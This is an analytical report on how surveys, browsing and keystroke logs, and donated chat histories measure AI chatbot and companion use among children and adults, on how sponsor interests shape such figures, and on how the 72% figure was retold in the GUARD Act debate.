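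These percentages look small partly because the participants browsed so much. They made more than 14 million visits, or at least 160 per person per day, so 0.44% is very roughly five visits to an AI site per person each week. A visit is also a poor unit for comparing a chatbot with a search engine, because an hour's conversation with ChatGPT can take place on one page, while booking a hotel may take twenty.

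McKinley's team also asked the members of the public how often they used AI. The answers correlated only moderately with the browsing data, which Dolan takes as a sign that self-reports alone are unreliable. That may be so, but the mismatch is partly due to the logs, which covered only Google Chrome and no phone apps. A participant who truthfully reported using ChatGPT every day on a phone would appear to be exaggerating.

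### What a parental monitoring app recorded

The most detailed logs of children's AI use come from Aura, an American company that sells a monitoring app for parents to install on a child's phone or tablet. If the family also switches on Aura's on-screen keyboard, the company can see what the child types and in which apps. Aura staff and researchers at the University of North Carolina have published two studies of these data.

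Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, counted how many children used AI apps between September 2024 and April 2025. Of the 8,218 children with any keyboard data, they kept the 6,488, aged 4 to 17, who had at least 14 days of it. For ChatGPT they could also use records of internet traffic. Overall, 31.9% of the children had used an AI app. The share was 9.4% at ages 8 and 9, 20.5% at 10 to 12, 42.0% at 13 and 14, and 50.4% at 15 to 17.

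Most of these children hardly used AI apps. The median user spent 0.18 minutes (11 seconds) a day on them, or about 25 minutes in total over the average child's 141 days of data. A small group of heavy users, one of whom averaged nearly three hours a day, raised the mean to 2.37 minutes a day, 13 times the median. The researchers detected most apps through typing, so the data may leave out some of the time children spent reading answers.

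Few children used apps marketed for companionship. PolyBuzz was used by 2.7% of the whole sample and Character AI by 2.0%. Seven such apps had at least ten users each, and their user counts add up to 423. The share of the sample that used at least one of these seven is between 2.7%, if the users overlapped as much as possible, and 6.5%, if no child used more than one.

The logs agree well with a survey on the simpler question of who uses chatbots at all. Common Sense Media's *The Dawn of the AI Era* (2024) found that 51% of 13- to 18-year-olds had used one. Maheux and colleagues note similar figures in their logs, which come to 45% for ages 13 to 17 combined. Some of this agreement may be luck. The logs are more recent than the survey, which should raise their figure, but they leave out web browsers, which should lower it. Even so, if half of the teenagers who claimed to use chatbots had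 been making it up, the logged figure would probably have been much lower.

### From days to children

The second Aura study, *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* by Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, analysed the keystrokes of 3,363 young AI users between January and September 2025. The researchers grouped the text into 42,355 "user-app-days", each containing everything one child typed into one AI app on one day, and used a language model to assign themes to each. The model marked 62% of user-app-days as using AI as a tool, for example for homework, and 15% as sexual role-play.

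It would be easy to quote the second result as "15% of children have sexual conversations with AI". But a child who used an app on 200 days counts 200 times in that percentage, and a child who tried one once counts once. The study also gives the share of users who had at least one day with each theme:

| Theme | Share of user-app-days | Share of users | Days per user with the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
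| Use as a tool | 62.2% | 83.1% | 9.4 |
| Violence | 15.3% | 20.9% | 9.2 |
| Sexual role-play | 15.1% | 16.2% | 11.8 |
| Romantic role-play | 8.4% | 14.8% | 7.1 |
| Friend-like conversation | 6.2% | 25.3% | 3.1 |
| Support for sadness or anxiety | 3.1% | 12.4% | 3.1 |

The last column is the number of days with a theme divided by the number of users who had any. It explains why the two percentages are so close for sexual role-play and so far apart for friend-like conversation:

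share of days = share of users × (days with the theme per user who has it / all days per user)

The average user had 12.6 user-app-days. For sexual role-play, the formula gives 16.2% × 11.8 / 12.6, or 15.1%. For friend-like conversation, it gives 25.3% × 3.1 / 12.6, or 6.2%. Sexual role-play occurred on more than twice as many days as friend-like conversation, even though considerably fewer children engaged in it, because those who did came back to it much more often.

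The 16.2% figure applies only to children who used AI apps, and in the earlier Aura study 31.9% of children did. If that share also held in 2025, about 5% of the monitored children had a sexual role-play with a chatbot. The true share may be higher, since AI use was probably growing.

The theme labels are also uncertain. Two people labelled records independently, and their average kappa on 40 shared records was 0.70, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The language model had an F1 score of 0.81, averaged over the themes, when tested against 360 human-labelled records. Assuming this score applied to sexual role-play, the true share of days would be about 10% if all the errors were false alarms and about 22% if they were all misses.

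Sexual role-play is probably easier to recognise than most themes, so its range should be narrower. The figures for rare themes are less certain. If the 40 double-labelled records had the same mix as the full data, only one or two involved support for sadness or anxiety, far too few to measure agreement. The study also defines friend-like conversation broadly, giving "How are you doing today?" as one example.

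The study's most alarming finding is that sexual role-play appeared on 11% to 19% of user-app-days among children under 12. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, sexual and romantic role-play each appeared on 2% to 8%. But the youngest groups are small enough that one or two very active children could change an age group's figure substantially. The 10-year-old group had 122 children and 1,196 user-app-days, and the most active user in the study had 364. Parents enter the ages, apparently with some errors, since eight users were listed as one year old. Maheux and colleagues add that parents of younger children may be more likely to install such an app if the child already takes risks.

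### Why the logs are so far below 72%

The logs put the share of children who use companion apps at 3% to 7%, while Robb and Mann's survey found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. Almost everything about the two measurements differs:

| | Survey behind the 72% | First Aura study |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 13–17 | 4–17 |
| What counts | Any AI companion, including ChatGPT used as one | Apps marketed for companionship |
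| Period | Ever | 141 days on average |
| Chatbots inside Snapchat, Instagram and similar apps | Could count | Left out |
| Web browsers, voice and school computers | Could count | Left out |
| Less popular AI apps | Could count | Partly left out |
| Ways to avoid being counted | Answering "never" | Leaving the optional keyboard off, or using another device |
| Supervision | A parent may be nearby | A parent installed the app and can restrict others |
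| Families | Members of survey panels | Customers who pay for monitoring |
| Main source of false cases | Confusing ordinary ChatGPT use with companionship | A parent or sibling using the child's device |

Nearly all of these differences make the logged figure lower or the survey figure higher. The effect of age is limited, because even if all 423 companion-app users had been aged 13 to 17, they would be only 12.5% of that age group. The definition of a companion must matter much more. In the keystroke study, more than 450 children used ChatGPT in a friend-like way. They were over half of all the children who had friend-like conversations with any app, but a count of companion apps misses them.

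The effect of monitoring is harder to judge. Children who know that a parent has installed the app may avoid certain topics or turn off the keyboard before they start. Maheux and colleagues believe their data underestimate risky conversations for this reason, and because parents who pay for monitoring probably supervise their children more than others do. But some parents presumably buy the app because they are already worried about their child, which would bias the figures upward. The data don't show which effect is stronger.

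A better comparison uses the survey's narrower questions. About 45% of monitored teenagers used an AI app, so multiplying the keystroke study's percentages of users by 0.45 converts them to rough percentages of all teenagers.

| Use | Survey, share of ages 13–17 | Keystrokes, share of AI app users | Keystrokes, rough share of ages 13–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a friend | 9% | 25% | 11% |
| Romance or flirting | 8% | 15% | 7% |
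| Role-play | 12% | 18% | 8% |
| Emotional support | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The categories don't match exactly, and about a quarter of the users of known age were under 13. But where the survey and the logs measure something similar, they differ by at most a factor of two. So most of the gap between 72% and 3% probably arises because the survey's definition was broad and the list of companion apps was narrow, rather than because teenagers gave false answers.

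Comparing Thorn's survey with Aura's keystroke study gives no clear sign that children under-reported sexual or romantic conversations with chatbots to Thorn. As a share of all children, about 7% reported flirty, romantic or sexual conversations in Thorn's survey, and between 5% and 10% had romantic or sexual role-play in Aura's data. The gap is wider among chatbot users. In Thorn's survey, 11% of users aged 9 to 17 reported such conversations, while Aura's figure was at least 16% and could be as high as 31%, depending on how far the romantic and sexual role-play groups overlap. But the studies counted users differently. Thorn included anyone who had used a chatbot, even on a school laptop, whereas Aura included only children who typed into an AI app on a monitored phone or tablet.

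### Household and metered panels

Researchers studying adults can buy data from companies that pay people for permission to track their browsing. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used data on more than 200,000 households from a panel run by Comscore, an American audience measurement company. By the end of 2023, 9.3% of households had used ChatGPT on a home computer at least once, and a year later 16.3% had. ChatGPT's share of browsing time rose from 0.14% to 0.40%.

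Blank and colleagues overstate the agreement when they call these rates comparable to survey results. They cite a Pew survey from February 2024 in which 23% of American adults said they had used ChatGPT. The share of households in their data at that time must have been between 9.3% and 16.3%, probably nearer the lower figure, so the survey result was about twice as high. The real gap may be larger, because a household counts as a user if any member has tried ChatGPT.

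The paper gives good reasons to expect a lower number. The panel excludes employer-owned phones and computers, while the Pew figure includes use at work. Comscore's households also differ from the population. The head of household is aged 45 to 54 in 39% of them, compared with 18% of American households that use the internet. Weighting corrects for age and income, but not for willingness to have one's browsing recorded in exchange for free software.

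Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* analysed web browsing by 900 adults who had installed a tracking app. In March 2025, 13% of them visited the website of a chatbot or another generative AI tool. In a Pew survey in August 2024, one-third of adults said they had ever used a chatbot. The two figures could differ this much even if people reported their use accurately, because the survey asked about any past use, while the tracking covered one month and missed phone apps and unregistered devices.

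The same panel shows that logs are clearly better for measuring exposure to AI-written search summaries. That month, 58% of participants did at least one Google search that produced such a summary. Many people probably don't notice these summaries or don't think of them as AI, so a survey question about them measures awareness as much as exposure. A browsing record contains the address of the results page, so the researchers could check what appeared there.

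### Donated chat histories

Tracking software usually can't record both sides of a conversation, but users can download their own chat histories and share them with researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries to do this. The data contain about 825,000 "turns", each a message and ChatGPT's answer. A language model classified each turn by whether the person was treating ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion.

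How common companionship looks depends on the unit:

- 14.2% of all turns treated ChatGPT as a companion.
- In the average participant's chats, the share was 9.1% by mid-2025.
- Nearly 70% of participants had at least one such turn in a given month by mid-2025, up from about 40% in May 2024.

Like OpenAI's shares of weekly users, the last of these measures is very sensitive to errors. In a check on 262 turns, the model chose the same role as the human reviewers only 72% of the time. Participants averaged about 117 turns a month. If the model wrongly labelled one in every 100 ordinary turns as companionship, at random, 69% of participants would have at least one such turn in a month (1 − 0.99¹¹⁷) even if nobody used ChatGPT as a companion. The real effect is smaller, since errors cluster and many participants sent far fewer messages than the average. But an increase in messages could explain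 part of the rise from 40% to 70%. The increase in the average participant's share of companion turns, from 5.7% to 9.1%, is better evidence of a real change.

These participants were also unusually committed. They needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to take part, and had to be willing to sell their chats for five dollars.

There is a little evidence on how much refusals to donate records matter. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers asked 767 established ChatGPT users for a further set of records. The 425 who provided them used ChatGPT about as often as the 342 who didn't. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison excludes people who would never have joined such a study.

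Donated chats can also show whether people know what they use AI for. For *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) collected 140,000 prompts from 52 people and looked for requests for a judgement or decision on a personal question, such as whether to quit a job or leave a partner. Participants made more of these requests than they had reported, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the analysis of their own chats. A survey question about relying on AI for decisions would therefore probably give too low a figure, even if everyone answered honestly.

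### What logs can't measure

Logs are better than surveys for measuring which products people use, how often and for how long. They are usually also better for measuring what people talk about, if the classifier is accurate and people don't behave differently because someone is recording them. Researchers still need surveys to measure several other things that matter in debates over harm.

Feelings are the clearest example of what logs miss. A child may type the same violent story into a chatbot whether frightened, excited or bored. Aura's data also leave out the chatbot's replies, so the researchers can't tell whether the child or the chatbot steered a conversation towards violence. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used a short pop-up survey to ask users about their relationship with ChatGPT, then linked their answers to an automated analysis of their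 conversations. This lets researchers compare what people feel with what they do, but only for users who choose to answer the survey.

Consequences are even harder to measure. Logs can show that someone asked whether to leave a partner, but seldom whether they left or were better off for it. Self-reports alone aren't enough either, because errors in reported use can be related to the outcome being studied. In the study of 495 adolescents, those who reported more screen use over the past year had slightly more symptoms of anxiety and depression, but the logs showed no such link. Unhappy teenagers may overestimate their screen time, or their memories of a year may capture something that a few weeks of tracking missed. If the same thing happens with chatbots, a survey could find that heavy users are lonelier even if logged use is unrelated to loneliness. The best evidence would combine logged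 use with repeated questions about wellbeing.

Company logs and donated histories also cover only one service at a time. Of 408 people who donated ChatGPT histories in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 312 (76%) said they used another chatbot more than once a month. Someone might write code with ChatGPT and talk to a character on Character.AI, and ChatGPT's logs would include only the coding. Tracking software can follow a person from app to app on the same phone, but a survey is still the easiest way to ask about all the services a person uses.

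### Is therapy the top use of AI?

The best-known conflict between sources is about how much people use AI for emotional support. In April 2025 the Harvard Business Review published Marc Zao-Sanders's ranking of 100 uses of generative AI. *Artificial Intimacy* (2025) reports that the ranking was based on Reddit and Quora posts and on articles, and that "therapy/companionship" had risen from second place to first. Five months later, OpenAI's usage study classified 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about relationships and personal reflection.

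The two results can both be true because one is a rank and the other is a share. In *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, Zao-Sanders (2025) later reported that the top-ranked category, therapy and companionship, made up only about 4% of the data. There were well over 100 categories, averaging less than 1% each, so 4% was enough for first place.

The rank also depends on how finely the author divided the other uses. Zao-Sanders puts coding at 8% in the same research, twice therapy's share, and says that at least 20 of the 100 uses are about writing. If the ranking had combined these into one entry, writing might well have come first. OpenAI's study used much broader categories, and its top three covered 78% of messages.

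So the step from "top use" to 4% comes entirely from the unit, because the underlying data are the same. The step from 4% to 1.9% is a difference of about two percentage points, which Zao-Sanders attributes to the different methods. In relative terms it is still twofold, and several causes are mixed together in it:

- Forum posts over-represent emotional uses.
- Forum users write about Character.AI and Replika as well as ChatGPT, so their posts include companion use that OpenAI's logs can't contain.
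- One post can describe hundreds of messages, so even these two percentages have different units.
- Some emotional messages may be in OpenAI's other categories.

The first is a bias in the forum data, and the second is a gap in OpenAI's data. Neither author has published enough to tell the four apart. *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, a blog post that compares the two studies, notes that the ranking came without a methodology.

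Zao-Sanders defends forum posts as a way to learn what people feel strongly about, and notes that some people described their own psychotic episodes connected with chatbots on Reddit. That is a good reason to use forums, like incident lists, to discover new kinds of harm, but not to measure how common a use is.

Neither percentage measures the share of people, which could be far higher. In the keystroke study, support for sadness or anxiety appeared on only 3% of days but among 12% of users.

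The ranking has circulated much more widely than the 4% figure. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) opens by stating that a *Harvard Business Review* article described therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, but gives no share. In June 2026 the *Harvard Business Review* published a new edition of the ranking, again with therapy and companionship first.

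## Who pays for the figures and how they change in retelling

Most organisations that publish figures on AI harms have an interest in the result. High figures bring attention and political support to campaign groups, and customers to companies that sell protection. Low figures help AI companies argue that new rules aren't urgent. Much legislation is at stake, since American state legislators introduced about 126 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*.

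The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders have included Google and Microsoft, opposes a federal ban on AI companions for minors. Its paper *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* argues that most young people use companions as a tool and "don’t confuse them with a friend", but gives no figure for either claim. The first claim is plausible, at least for chatbots in general, because using AI as a tool was by far the most common theme in Aura's keystroke records. The second is wrong for a minority, since 9% of all teenagers in the companion survey, or about one in eight of those who had used a companion, said they use or view one as a friend or best friend.

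*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, an ITIF report (Ambrose, 2026), advises policymakers to avoid "moral panic" and aim safeguards at "documented harms". However, much of the documentation would have to come from logs that only the AI companies hold.

Some organizations have mixed interests. A chatbot company that plays down emotional use may still want investors to know how many people use its product. Common Sense Media, which wants AI companions banned for minors, announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024 to produce guidance for families.

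### What a sponsor can choose

A sponsor can influence a figure without falsifying anything, first by choosing the topic. A survey about upsetting conversations will produce a figure for how common those are, but not for how common comforting ones are.

The definition of a companion matters just as much, since counting ChatGPT as one adds tens of millions of users. A narrow definition lowers the prevalence figure and, when used in a law, reduces the number of products covered. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that tech companies are trying to get rules written in ways that exempt some of their key products.

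The sponsor also chooses whom to study. OpenAI's regular usage statistics leave out minors, and a security company can save money by using an opt-in panel. Then someone has to pick a headline, and most datasets offer several:

| Data | A headline that sounds high | A headline that sounds low |
|---|---|---|
| Companion survey | 72% of teens have used an AI companion | 87% of teens don't use one daily |
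| OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning | More than a million people a week | 99.85% of weekly users show no explicit sign |
| Aura's records of friend-like conversation | 25% of young AI users | 6% of the days on which they used an AI app |

All six are fair summaries of the published results.

The sponsor also decides what to leave unpublished. OpenAI hasn't released the error rates behind its mental health figures. A campaign group can withhold a survey that found nothing striking, and outsiders would never know.

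### Evidence from medicine

Nobody seems to have measured sponsorship effects in surveys about AI, but medical researchers have studied them for decades. Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on the subject in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, published in 2017. Studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely to report a favourable result if the manufacturer had sponsored them, and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable conclusion. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and better on one, so the difference probably comes from choices that these checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one.

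One such choice is what to publish. In 2008, Turner and colleagues compared 74 trials of antidepressants in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration with the versions in medical journals. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true share was 51%.

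Research on sugary drinks is closer to the debate over AI because it concerns harm from a popular product. In 2013, Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues examined reviews of the evidence on whether such drinks lead to weight gain. When the reviewers declared no ties to the food industry, 10 of 12 conclusions supported a link, compared with only one of six when they declared such ties. The numbers are small, but the gap is very large given that the reviewers were reading much the same literature.

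We can use these findings to decide what to look for in AI figures, but not how much to correct them. A ratio of 1.27 describes how often studies favour their sponsor, so it can't justify cutting a survey percentage by a fifth. Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials only because companies had to submit them to a regulator. Nobody has to register a survey about chatbots, so selective publication could be worse than in medicine. But drug trials mostly have sponsors with the same interest, while figures on AI come from both sides of the debate, and readers can sometimes compare them.

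### Common Sense Media

Common Sense Media opposed the use of AI companions by minors before it published its survey of them. Its summary of the report by Robb and Mann refers to an earlier risk assessment that recommended that no one under 18 use companions. In its introduction to its 2026 survey, Common Sense Media (2026) again describes its research as "clear" that AI companionship is unsafe for anyone under 18.

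Several things limit how much this interest can distort the numbers. NORC did the fieldwork for the companion survey, and the report prints the questions and the base of each percentage, so outsiders can find its weaknesses. The funders Robb and Mann name are two individual donors and two foundations, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Siegel Family Endowment, rather than companies with a product to sell. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed families in March 2026 with one polling firm that usually works for Republicans and another that usually works for Democrats. The survey found that children were generally more optimistic about AI than their parents, a result that people campaigning against AI companions would have no reason to invent.

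The survey's result on emotional support also matches that of the Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign, and this is some evidence that the fieldwork was sound.

The organisation's interest shows more clearly in what the summary emphasises. The summary begins with the 72% and calls the use of companions "mainstream teen behavior". It gives two more reassuring results near the end, that half of teenagers distrust advice from AI and that 80% put real friendships first, in a sentence mainly about younger teenagers trusting companions more than older teenagers do. The evidence would have better supported a headline saying that a third of teenagers use AI companions socially, which many parents would still have found alarming.

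### McAfee's survey of voice scams

In May 2023 McAfee, which sells antivirus software and identity protection, published *The Artificial Imposter*, a report on scams in which a criminal clones someone's voice with AI and uses it to ask a relative for money. It reported that a quarter of adults had some experience of such a scam. That figure combines the 10% who said scammers had targeted them personally with the 15% who said it had happened to someone they knew, so it is two and a half times the share who said they had been targets.

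According to McAfee's method statement, the market research firm MSI-ACI surveyed 7,054 adults online in seven countries, about 1,000 in each. Such surveys usually rely on opt-in panels. In Pew's tests, 8% of adults in opt-in samples said yes to most questions, whatever the subject. If McAfee's sample included a similar share of these people, they could account for most of the 10%.

Even honest respondents could not reliably know whether they had encountered an AI voice scam. Criminals were phoning grandparents and posing as their grandchildren long before AI could clone a voice, and bad phone lines helped them succeed. McAfee's own survey found that 70% of people weren't confident they could tell a cloned voice from a real one. Some respondents may have later decided that an ordinary scam call was AI, and anyone completely fooled by a clone would have answered no.

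The survey's figure for losses provides a rough check. McAfee reported that 77% of victims had lost money. If "victims" means people whom scammers had targeted personally, nearly 8% of adults had lost money to AI voice scams by early 2023, soon after easy cloning tools became widely available. In the United States, that would be about 20 million people. Even if only one in 20 had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, it would have received a million reports. In 2022 it received about 2.4 million fraud reports of all kinds.

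The 10% figure is therefore probably far too high for AI voice scams, although it might be plausible for scam calls in general. McAfee's commercial interest could have produced this result without dishonesty, since a company that sells protection has little reason to pay for a better sample or ask how respondents knew the voice was artificial.

### Aura's staff as researchers

At the time of its keystroke study, Aura sold parental monitoring for $4.99 to $15.99 a month, so alarming findings about children's chats could bring it customers. Maheux and colleagues disclose that six of the paper's nine authors work for Aura, two of whom own shares in it. All four people who did the analysis worked for Aura. The two researchers who drafted the paper are from the University of North Carolina.

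The university side has interests too. One of its three authors has been a paid consultant, and another an expert witness, in lawsuits over social media.

Outsiders can ask for aggregate data if they sign an agreement, but they can't see the keystrokes, and the example messages in the paper are invented. This protects children, but nobody outside the project can check whether the model labelled sexual role-play correctly. The study's categories also draw partly on Common Sense Media's list of uses, so the survey and the logs are a little less independent of each other than they appear.

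Still, the paper's emphasis differs from what one would expect in an advertisement. The abstract leads with use as a tool and reports friend-like conversation as a share of days, although the share of users would have sounded much worse. According to the discussion, children sought emotional support relatively rarely, despite widespread public concern about it.

Aura and Common Sense Media could both tell critics that few others were collecting such data. Polls had mostly started at age 13, and Maheux and colleagues knew of no earlier study that used keystroke records to examine what people say to chatbots. This is a good defence, because anyone who rejected every figure from an interested source would have very little data on children under 12 and none on how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning. A sponsor's interest is a reason to examine the definition, the sample and the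 headline, but it isn't evidence that the figure is wrong.

### From the 72% to the GUARD Act

On 28 October 2025, three and a half months after the companion survey came out, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors. His office's press release, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), quotes him as saying, "More than seventy percent of American children are now using these AI products." A press release from Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), repeats the sentence word for word. Neither gives a source, but the survey's 72% is the obvious candidate.

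Whether the statement is true depends on what "children", "now using" and "these AI products" mean.

| Reading of the statement | Nearest figure | Over 70%? |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 13–17 who have ever used a companion, broadly defined | 72%, spring 2025 | Yes |
| Ages 13–17 who use a companion at least a few times a month | 52%, spring 2025 | No |
| Ages 13–17 who say they "ever use" a chatbot | 64%, autumn 2025 | No |
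| Ages 13–17 who have used a chatbot or companion | 73%, late 2025 | Yes |
| Ages 9–17 who have ever used a chatbot | 67%, March 2026 | No |
| Everyone under 18 who has ever used a companion | Roughly 20% to 42% | No |

The last row is a rough calculation. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 make up about five-eighteenths of all children. If no younger child had used a companion, 20% of all children would have used one. If every child aged 9 to 12 had also used one, the share would be 42%.

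The statement is therefore true if "children" means teenagers aged 13 to 17, "now using" includes anyone who has tried a companion once, and ChatGPT can count as a companion. Even then, the true figure could be as low as 68% because of the survey's sampling error. The statement is also true, at least by Thorn's figure, if it means ever having used any chatbot. It is false if "now using" means using companions regularly, and far from true if "children" means everyone under 18, which is how the bill defines a minor.

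In the same press release, Senator Chris Murphy, a cosponsor, made the stronger claim that nearly 70% of teenagers are turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship". The companion survey does not support this. About a third of companion users, or 24% of all teenagers, had chosen to discuss something serious with a companion instead of a person, and most of them probably still had friends.

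The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) contains no prevalence figure in its findings. They state that AI companions are increasingly common in apps that minors use, and that they can manipulate children's emotions and show them sexual content. Test prompts can provide evidence that a chatbot can do these things, so the argument for the bill doesn't depend on whether the true share of users is 72% or 33%.

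Robb and Mann's survey also counted ChatGPT as a companion if a teenager used it as one, while the bill defines a companion by how the chatbot behaves. The chatbot must simulate a lasting relationship or an emotional interaction. It must also suggest affection for the user, engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or present itself as a character or social being. A general chatbot that comforts a teenager after a break-up might meet this definition, in which case the ban could also affect classmates who use the same chatbot only for homework. If courts read the definition narrowly, it might cover little beyond services such as Character.AI, which 9% of teenagers used in autumn 2025. Under either reading, the 72% isn't a good estimate of how many teenagers the ban would affect.

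Some of the bill's critics have no obvious commercial interest. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups and privacy advocates consider the bill's language too broad. Hawley called its approach "very modest", according to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April 2026, and two members of the House introduced a companion bill the same day. Congress Docket's tracking page, *GUARD Act*, shows that the bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May. The full Senate doesn't seem to have voted on it by early December. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the Speaker of the House had signalled no action on AI before a recess that ran past the November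 elections. In November Hawley had a different child safety measure in an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. That measure would let more victims of abuse sue online platforms, according to Mollenkamp (2026) in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. The GUARD Act will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

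### What gets lost in retelling

Hawley's sentence replaces "ever" with "now" and teens with children, both of which are very common changes. Another common change is omitting that a percentage covers only users. The companion survey shows how much each of these changes can matter.

| Change | Accurate figure | Figure as retold | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ever used" becomes regular use | 52% of teenagers | 72% | 1.4 times |
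| Teens become all children | 20% of under-18s, if no one under 13 has used a companion | 72% | 3.6 times |
| Users become everyone | 24% of teenagers have felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did | 34% | 1.4 times |

When several of these changes occur together, their effects multiply. Suppose someone turned the last result into "a third of American children are regularly disturbed by AI companions". In the survey, 6% of users had frequently felt uncomfortable, which is about 4% of all teenagers. If no younger child felt the same way, that would be about 1% of everyone under 18, so the retold figure would be nearly 30 times too high.

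These mistakes don't always favour the campaigners. Education Week's mistake about the base of the 33%, for example, made that figure too low. Some mistakes concern things rather than people, such as the headlines that treated Amazon's tipline reports as AI-generated images. But people are more likely to repeat a large, surprising number than a small one, so the errors that keep circulating are probably mostly overstatements.

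Peer review doesn't reliably catch errors in how figures are retold. Maheux and colleagues write that 72% of "US youth" report having engaged with a chatbot as a simulated companion, then list role-play, casual chat, emotional disclosure and social practice. A reader could easily conclude that nearly three-quarters of young people do these things, though only a third of teenagers reported a social use. The same paper gives the age range of Pew's 2025 survey of chatbot use as 13 to 22, but it was 13 to 17.

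## What evidence a policy decision should require

Pollsters, government statisticians and epidemiologists have each written rules for publishing figures like the ones in these debates. The rules mostly cover what publishers must disclose so that readers can judge the figures.

### Disclosure codes

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, revised its ethics code in June 2026, citing the growing use of AI as one of the main reasons (AAPOR, 2026). *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) requires anyone who releases survey results to name the sponsor and the original source of the money. They must publish the exact wording of the questions and anything earlier in the questionnaire that might have influenced the answers. They must also state whether they drew the sample at random, from volunteers or from both, how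 many interviews came from each source, and how they weighted and checked the data. The code also prohibits describing answers from a language model as a poll.

The companion survey behind the 72% does well by these rules. Robb and Mann printed the definition and the questions, named the funders, and gave the number of interviews from each of the two panels. But under AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*, members also expect researchers to share their data on request after a year at most, with identifying details removed, or expect the sponsor to explain why that isn't possible. The survey came out in July 2025, so the year is over. With the data, an outsider could compare the two groups of teenagers and count how many of the 72% ticked only "as a tool or program".

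AAPOR's rules also cover content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories. This is essentially what OpenAI did to estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. To comply, the company would have to publish the dates of the conversations, the rules for including them, the full guide to the categories, and how people checked the software's classifications. AAPOR's definition of public opinion research is broad and includes the systematic collection of information about individuals' behaviour, though OpenAI might argue that analysing chat logs doesn't qualify. AAPOR can't force anyone to publish their methods, but it says it will censure researchers and companies that hide them, whether or not they are members.

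The code's most demanding rule requires researchers, after publication, to correct distortions of their data, including those by their own sponsors, in a forum as similar as possible to the one where the distortion appeared. Under this rule, Thorn's researchers would have to correct a press release that seems to have presented a figure for people up to age 20 as a figure for teenagers. Robb and Mann would have to publicly correct a senator who, while promoting the GUARD Act, applied their figure for teenagers to "American children".

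In Britain, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) also sets standards for how public bodies use numbers in speeches, interviews, press releases and social media posts. Public bodies must give their sources and explain important limitations, and they must not cherry-pick figures, take them out of context or present them as more certain than they are. According to the regulator's *Transition Guidance* (2025), this has applied since the new edition came out in October 2025. A British minister who repeated the senator's sentence without a source would break at least two of these standards.

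The regulator may investigate such cases, but the standards depend largely on officials' willingness to follow them. Civil Service World's *Statistics regulator calls for greater transparency in government comms* reports on a review that found "good progress" in ministerial departments but only "some improvement" in awareness among communications staff, who write many of the press releases.

Two of the British rules for official statistics address problems that disclosure alone can't solve. Producers announce their releases in a 12-month calendar, so outsiders would notice if a survey with dull results never appeared. They also keep policy statements out of statistical releases, whereas Common Sense Media announced the 72% together with its support for a ban. Charities and companies can adopt the code voluntarily. More than 35 producers of non-official data have done so, according to an abstract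 for the ISI World Statistics Congress.

Medical researchers have a reporting checklist called STROBE for observational studies, in which they observe people without assigning them a treatment. *The Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE) Statement* (von Elm, Altman and colleagues, 2007) lists 22 items that a good report should cover. In July 2026, Murthy, Marchello and colleagues published *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology Enhanced Prevalence and Incidence Criteria*, an extension with 47 items for studies of how common a condition is. They developed it for typhoid and similar infections, then broadened it to other diseases and to injuries.

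The STROBE EPIC extension covers how researchers estimated the denominator, how they identified cases and whether they adjusted for under-reporting. It also covers anything that might have changed the figure without a change in the disease. Anyone who applied that last item to the 485,000 AI-related tipline reports would have had to ask whether a change in one company's scanning explained the increase.

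| Figure | What the publisher would have to add | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 72% of teenagers have used an AI companion | The data on request, or a reason for refusing | AAPOR |
| 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning | Dates, sample size, exclusions, full definitions and checks on the classifier | AAPOR |
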